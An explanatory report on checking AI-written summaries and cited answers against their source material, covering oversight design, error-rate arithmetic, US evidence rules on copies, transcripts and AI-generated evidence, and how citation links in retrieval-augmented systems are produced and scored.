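# Checking AI Outputs Against Their Sources as a Form of Human Oversight

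## What it means to tie an AI output to its source

Source checking is a form of human oversight in which a person compares a text written by an artificial intelligence (AI) system with its source material before anyone relies on it. The material may be a recording, a set of documents or passages retrieved from the web. Police departments use AI systems to draft reports from body-camera audio, clinics use them to draft notes from consultations, and search products use them to answer questions with citations. All of these systems make some mistakes, and their designers leave it to a person to catch them.

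Suppose an insurance adjuster phones a driver about a collision with a van and records the call. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, a language model summarizes the transcript in half a page, and the adjuster signs the summary and puts it in the claim file. The driver said "I didn't see the van until it was turning", but the transcript reads "I did see the van until it was turning", and the summary reads "The driver saw the van before it turned." Whoever decides the claim will probably read only the summary.

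### The four parts of the design

To guard against this error, the insurer has to keep the recording, link each sentence of the summary to a place in it, have the adjuster compare the two, and keep a record of the comparison.

The source is the recording, document or passage that the system used to make the output, or that the output cites. The adjuster could check the summary against either the transcript or the recording. The summary looks fine against the transcript, and only a check against the recording reveals the missing "n't". If an insurer deletes the audio once the transcript exists, no adjuster can find this mistake.

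Engineers use "grounding" to mean having a system write from supplied material rather than from what the model learned in training. Researchers also use the word for a property of the finished text, but their standards differ. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests for language models, tests whether a response is consistent with the document that came with the request. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026), a study of AI tools in regulated finance, requires only that the cited passage occur in the document. A summary could pass Ahuja's test by quoting the document exactly and still draw the wrong conclusion from the quotation.

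A source link is any pointer from a statement in the output to a place in the source, such as a citation, a quotation or a time-stamp. With a time-stamp, the adjuster can jump to the fourth minute of the call instead of playing all twenty. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for literature reviews written with AI help, requires every synthesized sentence to be traceable to a verified data field, a coding decision or an analysis confirmed against the source. Links start from the output, so anything the summary left out has no link, and an adjuster who follows every time-stamp may never learn that the driver also mentioned a broken traffic light.

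The record of the comparison is usually the least complete part of tying an output to its source. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), drawing on earlier work on AI auditing, describes a full record as one that includes what was checked, who checked it and how confident they were. Most organisations use only an attestation, a signed statement that the signer has reviewed the output and vouches for it. The California statute on AI-drafted police reports, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires an officer's signature, a saved first draft and an audit trail identifying the user and any footage behind the report, but none of these would show whether the officer played the footage.

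*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, describes a thought experiment in which two analysts receive the same AI-drafted brief, with figures from three companies' filings. One reads the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Both could sign the same attestation, although only the first checked the figures against the filings. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on a literature-review tool, makes the same distinction for on-screen checkpoints. If a single confirmation satisfies a checkpoint, it may certify only that the user reached that step. The paper recommends requiring more effort, such as opening a cited source, at the stages where an unnoticed error would do the most damage.

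### Genuine, matching and true

Comparing an AI output with its source shows only whether the two match. It doesn't show whether the source is genuine or whether what it says is true, though people often confuse these three questions.

Whether the adjuster's recording is genuine depends on its provenance, the record of where it came from and what was done to it. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), which introduces the web standard for such records, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality or reliability. For the phone call, this might be the telephone system's log, the time the file was saved and a list of later edits. If someone had cut thirty seconds from the audio, a summary that matched the recording perfectly might still misrepresent the call. With web sources, a model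 can also cite an article that does not exist. *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026), a study of how academics verify AI answers, treats checking that a source exists, judging its authority and comparing the claim with its text as separate tasks.

A passage supports a statement, and so matches it, when a careful reader would accept the statement on the basis of the passage. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a test. A statement s passes against a passage P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". The passage need not contain the statement's words. In one of the paper's examples, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out. It supports the statement that he was 25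 when the album came out, though the reader has to do the subtraction. A checker sometimes also needs the text around a statement. For example, a checker cannot test "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and which moment is meant.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of the test. A summary that faithfully reports the driver's words passes even if the driver was lying or misremembered. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a report from the US standards agency NIST, similarly notes that authentic content can still mislead, for instance when someone takes it out of context. A summary can also be true without being faithful to its source. If the driver did see the van but denied it on the phone, the faulty summary is true by accident but still misreports the call. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), on testing AI applications, describes both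 cases in general terms: an answer can be correct but ungrounded, or grounded but wrong because the source is wrong.

How much this limits source checking depends on what the text is for. A claim file should record what the driver said, so the adjuster mainly needs it to match the driver's statement. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose wants the right dose, so a faithful report of a web page with the wrong dose doesn't help.

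### The remaining error rate

A little arithmetic connects the checking to its purpose. Let e be the error rate before review, the share of outputs that are wrong when they reach the checker. Let v be the checking rate, the share of outputs that a person compares with the source, and d the detection rate, the share of errors that a person finds when making the comparison. Review removes an error only if someone checks that output and also notices the error, so it removes a share v × d of all errors:

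remaining error rate = e × (1 − v × d)

Suppose the insurer produces 1,000 summaries and 50 are wrong, so e is 5%. Adjusters check 70% of the summaries and find 60% of the errors in those they check. Of the 50 wrong summaries, they check 35 and correct 21, which leaves 29. The insurer then changes its software so that nobody can sign without opening the recording. If adjusters look as carefully as before, they correct 30 of the 50. If they hurry because they have more recordings to open in the same working day, they may find only 40% of the errors and correct 20.

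| Checking regime | v | d | v × d | Outputs still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0% | – | 0% | 5.0% |
| Voluntary checking | 70% | 60% | 42% | 2.9% |
| Forced checking, same care | 100% | 60% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Forced checking, hurried | 100% | 40% | 40% | 3.0% |

Hurried checking does slightly worse than leaving the adjusters alone, though it lets the insurer report that adjusters check every summary. The two approaches break even at a detection rate of 42%.

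Factory inspectors have long used a related formula. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, in NIST's statistics handbook, gives an example with batches of 10,000 parts, 3% of them defective. Inspectors test 52 parts from each batch, and if they find more than three defective ones, they check the whole batch and replace every defective part. On average they inspect 753 parts per batch, a checking rate of about 7.5%, and about 2.8% of outgoing parts are still defective. That is 3% × (1 − 0.075), the formula above with d set to 100%. Perfect detection may be a fair approximation when a part is measured against a gauge. Some designers of AI systems also assume it for human readers. *BatteryLake* (2026), which describes a database of battery tests that AI agents help to compile, explicitly assumes that reviewers' decisions are correct when it computes its residual error. On that assumption,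 the insurer's voluntary regime would leave 1.5% of summaries wrong, about half the 2.9% in the table.

Detection takes time, so there is a trade-off between v and d. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) use a similar curve to model workers who hand tasks to AI. They reason that checking has diminishing returns because a first look catches the obvious errors, while deeper ones take more work to find, such as redoing a calculation.

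Diminishing returns favour forced checks. With κ at five minutes, the value Lijo uses for illustration, a detection rate of 60% takes about 4.6 minutes per checked summary, or 3.2 minutes averaged over all summaries when adjusters check 70% of them. If they spread the same total time evenly over all the summaries, d falls to 47%, but v × d rises from 42% to 47%, and only 2.6% of summaries stay wrong. On this curve, the hurried regime in the table does worse than voluntary checking only because adjusters also cut their total checking time, to about 2.6 minutes per summary. But if each check also takes two minutes to find the right place in the recording, spreading the same total time over every summary leaves 3.0% wrong, a little worse than voluntary checking. A time-stamp that removes the search can therefore determine whether a forced check helps.

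The formula also assumes that errors are no more likely in the unchecked outputs than in the checked ones. Adjusters might well skip the long, rambling calls, which are also the ones that software garbles. Huang and colleagues worry that load and time pressure weaken scrutiny where failures are most likely. If half of the 50 wrong summaries are among the 300 that nobody checks, adjusters see only 25 errors and correct 15, so 3.5% of summaries stay wrong instead of 2.9%. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on choosing which AI answers to send for review, gives the error rate among unreviewed outputs as e × (1 − R) / (1 − v), where R is the share of all errors that fall in the reviewed outputs. Here that rate is 8.3%, against 5% if errors were evenly spread. Replacing v with R corrects the main formula.

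Letting adjusters choose which summaries to check can also reduce errors. If experienced adjusters sense which summaries look odd, and 45 of the 50 errors fall among the 700 they open, only 2.3% of summaries stay wrong. Hurried checking of every summary leaves 3.0% wrong, regardless of how well the adjusters would have chosen. A rule requiring them to check everything would therefore leave fewer errors than adjusters who choose badly, but more than those who choose well. The insurer cannot judge the rule without knowing how well its own adjusters choose.

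### Why the design appeals

The adjuster can check a claim against its source without understanding how a language model works or knowing what happened at the junction. The adjuster only has to hear a sentence, read a sentence and judge whether they agree. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for assessing documents, gives reviewers excerpts from the source so that they can verify a claim without redoing the whole evaluation. This kind of checking is useful to an organisation that must show human oversight of a system few of its staff could explain. The EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to allow for human oversight, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III.

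People can skip comparing an output with its source even when the comparison is easy. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, argue that giving people the means to check a chatbot's answer cannot by itself prevent overreliance, their term for accepting wrong AI answers, because the user still decides whether to check. People who do check may still miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. For example, an adjuster who has just read in an AI output that the driver saw the van may hear that in the recording even if the driver didn't say it.

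Designers usually respond by adding friction, meaning a step, delay or effort that the interface imposes before the user can go on. The insurer's rule that nobody signs without opening the recording is an example. Software can enforce and log the opening, so v is easy to raise and report. Software cannot enforce attention in the same way, and an organisation can measure d only by planting known errors or auditing finished work. The central question about these designs is therefore whether forced checks raise v × d or only v.

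## What evidence law requires before a copy, transcript or summary can replace the original

Courts had rules about substitutes for originals long before software could write a summary. The US Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states have used as a model for their own, deal with them in two parts. Authentication concerns whether an item is what the party offering it says it is. The best-evidence rule concerns whether that party may prove what a writing, recording or photograph contains with a substitute for the original.

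Suppose an investigator working for the van's owner interviews the driver for 40 minutes and records the conversation, and an AI system writes a one-page summary from the recording. The owner sues the driver over the collision and offers the summary to prove that the driver admitted seeing the van. The hearsay rule generally bars out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert, but it doesn't bar a party's own words when the other side offers them. The court can therefore admit the driver's words, but the parties dispute how the owner may prove what the driver said.

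### Authentication

Rule 901(a) requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims it is. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The trial judge only has to find that a reasonable jury could believe the recording is genuine. A judge who puts the odds at 40% can still admit it if reasonable jurors could put them above 50%. The investigator's testimony, "I made this recording, and this is the interview", would normally be enough. The driver can still tell the jury that someone tampered with the file.

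The AI summary meets the same standard just as easily. If the investigator testifies that the software produced this page from that recording, the page is authentic because it is what the owner says it is, even though it may be wrong about the van.

Rule 901(b) lists ways of authenticating an item, and paragraph (9) comes closest to addressing the accuracy of software. It allows evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". Its drafters in the 1970s had X-rays and computers in mind. An X-ray machine works much the same way each time, so proof that it works is good evidence about any one picture. A language model may summarize 95 interviews out of 100 correctly and reverse the meaning of a sentence in each of the others. Evidence about the system in general therefore does little to show whether a particular summary is one of the wrong ones.

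Since 2017, parties have been able to authenticate many electronic records without calling a witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies in writing that an electronic process or system produced the record and that the process gives accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. For these copies, the qualified person certifies that a process of digital identification confirms the copy. Under both rules, the party must give the opponent notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate. A certificate settles only authenticity. According to Furman's report, the official note to Rule 902(13) leaves an opponent free to object that the information is unreliable.

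The usual process of digital identification is to compare hash values. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, which allows about 10^77 possible values. The same file always gives the same value, and changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. If the copy in court has the same hash value that the investigator computed for the recording on the day of the interview, the two files are almost certainly identical.

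A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone took the first hash. If the investigator cut thirty seconds out before then, the hashes still match. A mismatch can also be harmless, since converting the recording to another audio format changes the hash even if nobody could hear the difference. Comparing the hash of a summary with the hash of the recording can't show whether the summary is accurate, because hashes don't reflect similarity in content. Even two summaries that differ by a single "not" have hashes as different as those of two unrelated files.

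### Signed content credentials

Content credentials extend this idea from a single comparison to a record of the file's history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, sets the standard for them. A recorder or editing program that follows the standard writes a manifest, a package of statements about the file, such as what made it and how it was edited. It adds a hash of the content to the manifest, then signs the manifest with a private cryptographic key. A certificate ties that key to a company, program or device.

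Anyone who receives the file can run software that recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the matching public key and looks up whether a trusted issuer granted the certificate. If someone altered the audio and left the old manifest in place, the hashes differ and the check fails. If someone trimmed the audio in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest that names the earlier version as an ingredient. A reader can then follow the chain back to the recorder if every program along the way added a manifest. Many programs drop the credentials when they save or upload a file, so a missing manifest proves little.

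An AI system could sign the interview summary in the same way, with the recording listed as its ingredient. A valid signature would show that this system issued the summary and that nobody has changed it since. No step compares the summary with the recording, so a summary that turned "I didn't see the van" into "I saw the van" would pass every check. Credentials can help a reviewer find the right recording and trust that it is intact, but somebody still has to listen to it to check the summary.

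### When the original is required

Rule 1002 requires an original to prove the content of a writing, recording or photograph, unless another rule or a federal statute provides otherwise. The software's only source for the interview was the audio file, so using its summary to prove what the driver said means proving what the recording contains. The owner therefore needs an original of the recording or an exception to the rule.

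Rule 1001 defines the original of a recording as the recording itself or any counterpart that its maker intended to have the same effect. For electronically stored information, the original also includes any printout, or other output readable by sight, that accurately reflects the information. The argument that a transcript is such an output of an audio file is weak, because a transcript leaves out pauses, tone and emphasis. The argument is weaker still for a summary, which also leaves out most of the words.

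Rule 1003 admits a duplicate on the same terms as the original unless the opponent raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or the circumstances make it unfair to use the duplicate, for example because the copy holds only part of the interview. A duplicate must come from a technique that accurately reproduces the original. A copy of the audio file qualifies, but the AI summary does not, because it rewords the conversation.

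Rule 1004 excuses the owner from producing the original in four situations:

- all the originals are lost or destroyed, and the party offering the substitute did not lose or destroy them in bad faith;
- no available court process can obtain an original;
- the opponent had control of the original, knew that it would be a subject of proof and failed to bring it;
- the content is not closely related to a controlling issue.

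The last of these doesn't help the owner, because what the driver said about the van is the controlling issue. The others don't help either while the investigator still has the file.

The bad-faith condition decided *Seiler v. Lucasfilm* (1986). Lee Seiler, an artist, claimed that the giant walking machines in *The Empire Strikes Back* copied drawings he had made years before the film. He couldn't produce those drawings, so he offered reconstructions made after the film came out. The trial judge found that he had lost or destroyed the originals in bad faith and excluded the reconstructions, which ended the case. The federal appeals court for the western states agreed. Without the originals, no one could tell whether Seiler had redrawn his old creatures from memory or from the film.

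The result is very different when the original is lost innocently. Suppose the investigator's software deletes all audio after 30 days, and it deleted the recording before anyone expected a lawsuit. Rule 1004 then allows other evidence of the content. It does not rank the substitutes, so the owner may offer the summary even if a full transcript exists. Under Rule 1008, the jury decides whether the summary accurately reflects the lost recording. The summary therefore becomes usable just when nobody can check it against the recording. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure discourages deletion. It lets a court act against a party that failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic data once it should have expected a lawsuit, if the loss harms the other side and nothing can replace the data. The court can tell jurors to presume that the lost recording was unfavourable only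 if it finds that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it.

Rule 1007 gives the owner another way to avoid producing the original. A party may prove a recording's content by the opposing party's own testimony or written statement. If the driver read the summary after the interview and signed it as correct, the owner could argue that it is now the driver's written statement about the recording. The signature has this effect because the driver is the one an error would hurt. The investigator's signature would not satisfy the rule.

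### Summaries as evidence and summaries as aids

Rule 1006 is the only federal rule of evidence that expressly lets a summary replace its sources. It applies to material too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. Six hundred hours of recorded calls would probably qualify, since playing them for six hours a day would take 100 trial days. A 40-minute interview doesn't qualify, because the jury can listen to it in one sitting.

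The party offering such a summary must let the other parties examine or copy the originals or duplicates at a reasonable time and place, and the judge may order the party to bring them to court. The underlying material must itself be admissible, although the party need not put it in evidence. Judges also usually want testimony from someone who prepared the summary or supervised the work, so that the opponent can ask how that person chose what to include. A party that used AI to summarize 600 hours of calls would need a witness who could answer such questions, and someone who had only typed a prompt could answer few of them.

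This condition gives the source to the person with the best reason to look for errors. The insurance adjuster in the earlier example loses time by checking a finished summary and gains little from finding a mistake. A defendant facing a damaging summary has much more to gain, so both the checking rate and the detection rate should be higher. But the protection depends on money and time. A large company can pay people to listen to 600 hours of calls, while a defendant with one overworked lawyer may never open the files.

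Rule 107, in force since December 2024, treats a summary that only helps jurors follow other evidence as an "illustrative aid". The judge may allow one unless the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its usefulness. An aid is not evidence, and jurors may not have it while they deliberate unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause. The owner could therefore play the interview and ask to show the AI summary alongside it, perhaps as a list of topics with timestamps. A judge would have good reason to refuse a page stating "The driver admitted seeing the van", since the jury has to decide whether the driver admitted it.

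### Why the rule exists and where it stops

The reasons for preferring originals apply almost unchanged to AI summaries. Small differences in wording can decide a case about a contract, a will or a confession, and people remember wording badly. An original may also show signs of tampering that a copy hides, and it includes the passages that a party would rather leave out of a summary. The drafters of the federal rules acknowledged that a rule preferring originals was less needed now that each side can demand the other's documents before trial. They kept it because such demands still don't reach some originals.

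The rule applies only when someone is trying to prove the contents of a record. In *Meyers v. United States* (1948), prosecutors wanted to prove what a witness had told a Senate subcommittee. A stenographer's transcript existed, but they called the subcommittee's lawyer to testify instead. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., allowed it because the lawyer was describing testimony he had heard, not the contents of the transcript. Judge Prettyman dissented, arguing that the transcript was plainly the better evidence.

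By the same reasoning, the investigator may testify from memory about what the driver said without producing the recording. The law therefore bars an AI summary of the recording but admits a human recollection that may well be less accurate. One justification is that the driver's lawyer can cross-examine the investigator and then play the recording to contradict a mistake.

No such rule applies outside court. The insurer may settle the claim on the summary alone, and a hospital may treat a patient based on an AI-drafted note, without either having to produce the recording first. Even in court, the rule applies only if somebody objects, so if the driver's lawyer does not object to the summary, the jury may rely on it like any other evidence.

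### Transcripts of recordings

US courts usually treat the recording of a wiretap or police interview as the evidence and the transcript as an aid to listening. Jurors read along while the recording plays, and the judge tells them that if they notice a difference, they must go by what they hear. The recording prevails because the transcript is one listener's opinion of what the recording contains.

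In *United States v. Robinson* (1983), the federal appeals court covering Ohio and nearby states set out an order of preference for handling such transcripts. Ideally, both sides agree on a text. If they can't, the transcriber should verify its accuracy, and the judge should independently check it against the recording before the jury reads it. Giving the jury a version from each side is the least preferred option. With a machine transcript, a party would need someone to take the transcriber's place, and that person could vouch for the text only after listening to the recording.

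The instruction to trust the recording works only if jurors can understand it independently of the transcript. That is doubtful when the audio is poor, since experiments have shown that a transcript can change what listeners hear. It is impossible when the recording is in a language the jurors don't speak. Liesa Richter, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma who advises Furman's committee, has argued that the best-evidence rule doesn't work when jurors cannot understand the original. A recording in Spanish is formally the best evidence of its own content, but an English-speaking juror can learn almost nothing from it and has to rely on the translation, however the judge classifies that translation.

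In *United States v. Fuentes-Montijo* (1995), the appeals court for the western states also thought it made no sense to give jurors the usual instruction that a foreign-language recording controls over its English translation. The court saw a danger when some jurors were bilingual, because they could act as unsworn translators in the jury room, where neither side could question them. Courts therefore commonly admit the translation as evidence and have jurors accept it. The translation has to be checked earlier, when each side's translator compares it with the recording and the parties argue over the differences.

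Richter's point matters for AI because the people who are supposed to check outputs against sources often can't understand those sources. A link to Spanish audio doesn't help a reviewer who speaks no Spanish, and a link to a technical paper doesn't help a lay reader. Keeping the original is useful only if someone who can understand it compares the output with it.

### Proposed Rule 707

The best-evidence rule controls substitutes for a source, so it does little when a party presents an AI output as a finding in its own right, such as a facial-recognition match. If a human expert gave the same opinion, Rule 702 would require the party to show that the opinion was more likely than not reliable. Furman's report describes a gap when no expert testifies, for instance when a witness merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

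The committee published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to close the gap. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an article published by the *Texas Law Review*, quotes the proposal, which covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. A court could admit this evidence only if it met the standards for expert testimony, which require that it help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments.

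The proposal drew more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings, according to the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it, reasoning that AI outputs often function like expert testimony. The Department of Justice opposed it, and Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the department's view that the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already cover such evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation, a legal advocacy group, shared the goal of keeping out unreliable testimony, but its *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) warns that the rule would let in more of it. A rule that explains how to offer AI output without an expert may suggest to lawyers that they no longer need to hire one.

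Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. One witness in the January hearing papers from U.S. Courts (2026) searched the case law and found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both claims may be right, since the witness searched only for generative AI, which doesn't include facial recognition. A search of published opinions would also miss evidence that nobody challenged.

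The committee redrafted the rule in response. The May 2026 version replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" because most commenters found the older term too broad. It also requires advance notice to the opponent. The offering party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a judge may accept other proof, such as validation studies showing a low error rate. Under the draft note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, what records it keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output.

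Even this version might not cover the interview summary. It applies only where Rule 702 would govern the same evidence from a human witness, and a person needs no expertise to listen to an English conversation and summarize it. The driver's lawyer would have to argue that the software did something only an expert could do, such as clean up unintelligible audio, identify a voice or translate. For an ordinary summary, the best-evidence rule would still be the stronger objection.

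Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes using the hearsay rule instead. In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he observes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Witnesses generally cannot repeat what another person told them, and Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts would then admit such statements only through the framework they already use for human hearsay. This would cover the interview summary whether or not it resembled expert opinion, because the page is the software's own statement about what the driver said. Furman's committee doubts that hearsay law fits, since its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But Bellin's proposal doesn't depend on questioning the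 machine, because hearsay law also excludes statements, and admits some of them because of the circumstances in which the speaker made them.

### The dispute over Rule 901(b)(9)

Rule 901(b)(9) applies a low standard of proof to a question about accuracy. A party that offers AI output can argue that some evidence of an accurate process is enough, even though Rule 702 would set a higher standard for an expert who gave the same opinion. The *Texas Law Review* article discusses a proposal by the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried to drop Rule 901(b)(9).

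The committee would keep the accuracy requirement in Rule 901(b)(9) but make it matter less. The draft note to Rule 707 treats that requirement as part of the stricter reliability test. Evidence that passes Rule 702 or 707 would automatically satisfy Rule 901(b)(9), but satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) alone would not make evidence admissible. This ranking is sensible but has no legal force unless the committee's superiors adopt the rule. Until then, a party offering AI output without an expert can still cite the lower standard, and its opponent has to persuade the judge that Rule 702 applies anyway.

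### The draft rule on deepfakes

Rule 707 covers output that everyone knows came from AI, while the committee's draft Rule 901(c) covers fabricated items that a party presents as genuine, such as a recording of a cloned voice admitting to having seen the van. A party who claims that an item is a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it, in whole or in part. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness's statement that "that's the interview" would ordinarily no longer be enough, because an honest witness can mistake a good fake for a genuine recording.

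The draft requires an initial showing so that lawyers can't demand a forensic inquiry into every video just by calling it fake. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the committee's papers, lists eight kinds of evidence that Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, has suggested for that showing. They include inconsistent time-stamps, a missing native file and gaps in the chain of custody. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the item itself. If courts follow the list, a party that kept the original file and a full record of its handling will be in a much better position than one with only a copy.

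The rule wouldn't help against an inaccurate summary that openly comes from an AI system. The committee has also hesitated to adopt the rule for deepfakes, because courts have reported so few. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges in January 2026. Brinsa reports that 931 replied (a 45% response rate) and that only 15 of them (1.6%) had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake.

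The figure includes only challenges, so it misses any fake that nobody questioned. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, which led to an indictment. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explanation, and the fabrication emerged in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction. Nobody has established that AI produced the material, but the case shows that fabricated evidence can lead to criminal charges without any court ruling on whether it is genuine.

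### What came of the October 2026 meeting

In May 2026 the committee decided not to seek another round of comment on the revised Rule 707, and it also held back Rule 901(c). It wanted to hear from technology experts in the autumn. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), describes the purpose of the October symposium as deciding whether either rule was necessary and, if so, how to make it workable. The only evidence rules among the changes that the judiciary published in August were 104 and 902, according to U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026).

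The committee met in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, did not believe there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Anderson added that each company has its own watermarking system, so there is no universal way to verify content. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, told the committee that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. Both have worked on content credentials, so they know the field well but also have a professional interest in provenance as the alternative to detection.

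The meeting did not bring either rule into force. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project amid worries about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. Bellin's abstract already treats the published version of Rule 707 as dead. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. For now, a party that wants to keep an AI summary out of a federal trial has to rely on the older rules, and its lawyer has to think to ask for the recording.

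## How a statement is linked to a source passage, and what the link proves

Keeping the original is useful only if a checker can find the relevant passage in it. A research report by an AI system may draw on hundreds of web pages, and few readers will search them all for the basis of one sentence, so most such systems attach source links to individual statements. Different processes can produce links that look identical, and what a reader can conclude from a link depends on which process produced it.

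### Three ways of making a link

Most AI search tools find their sources before they write, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A search program cuts documents into short passages, ranks them by how well they match the question and copies the best few into the model's prompt, each with a number. The model then cites these numbers as it writes its answer. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT instructions, two worked examples of a cited answer and five 100-word passages for each question. They chose short passages partly because a person can check 100 words more easily than a whole web page.

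With this method, software can confirm that every cited passage exists and was in the prompt, but not that the passage supports the statement, because the model predicts a citation number the same way it predicts any other word. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss copied internal activity between runs of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to see which of its parts affected whether it added a citation. Many parts contributed, and no single module handled citations. The study did not map the parts that produce the answer, so it doesn't show whether a citation reflects where the answer came from.

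A system can also write first and look for support afterwards. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory, and a program then attached to each sentence the closest match among 100 retrieved passages. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, these answers contained 38% of the expected facts, compared with 40% for answers written from retrieved passages. But the citations fully supported only 27% of the sentences, compared with 74% when the model cited while writing. The link proves only that the passage exists and resembles the sentence. A passage can resemble a sentence and still contradict it, as "The driver never saw the van" does "The driver saw the van".

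More elaborate versions of this method do much better. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B. On Gao's questions, the best method that added citations afterwards found 75% of the reference citations, while its counterpart that cited while writing found 37%. Two library experts who judged samples of the answers found every claim properly backed in 78% of those with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. One likely reason for the contrast with Gao's result is that the better method searches repeatedly and verifies each citation before attaching it, while Gao's program took the nearest match without checking. On a dataset of single claims to verify, citing while writing was more accurate (94% against 75%) but found far fewer of the reference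 citations (27% against 74%).

The strictest kind of link is an exact quotation. The system copies a string of words from the source, and a program rejects the quotation if it can't find that string there. A quotation that passes can't be invented, but it can still mislead. Suppose the driver in the collision had said "If I'd seen the van, I would have braked." The quotation "I'd seen the van" would pass, but on its own it means that the driver had seen the van, when the full sentence implies the driver hadn't.

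*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in two open research systems that copy snippets from web pages. A language model compared each snippet with the full document. In 3.8% of 189 snippets from one system and 6.4% of 110 from the other, copying had removed necessary context, so the document did not support the snippet as it stood. Those rates are low compared with the 62% of sampled sentences that had a mistake when the first system summarized all the documents found by a search. But an exact match ensures only that the quoted words are accurate, not that a summary draws the right conclusion from them.

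### What counts as support

Most of this research judges statements by the "According to P, s" test from Rashkin and colleagues, which they call Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). The system has to supply the passages P along with the statement s, so a true statement with no source fails. P may be several passages, which the reader may combine.

To apply the test, raters first decide whether they can tell what the statement means in its context, and only then whether the source supports it. The answer can depend on when someone makes the statement. A passage saying that George Harrison died in November 2001 supports "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" in 2021 but would not have supported it in 2010.

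Whether a source supports a statement also depends on what the reader already knows. In another of the paper's examples, the source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the statement gives 558 minutes for the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The addition is correct, but the source supports the statement only for a reader who knows that those three films make up the trilogy. Two checkers can therefore disagree about the same link even if neither has misread anything.

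### Citation recall and citation precision

In the ALCE benchmark, Gao and colleagues turned this standard into two scores that a program can compute. A language model trained to detect whether one text implies another replaces the human reader. Citation recall measures how many statements have full support from their citations, and citation precision measures how many citations contribute to that support.

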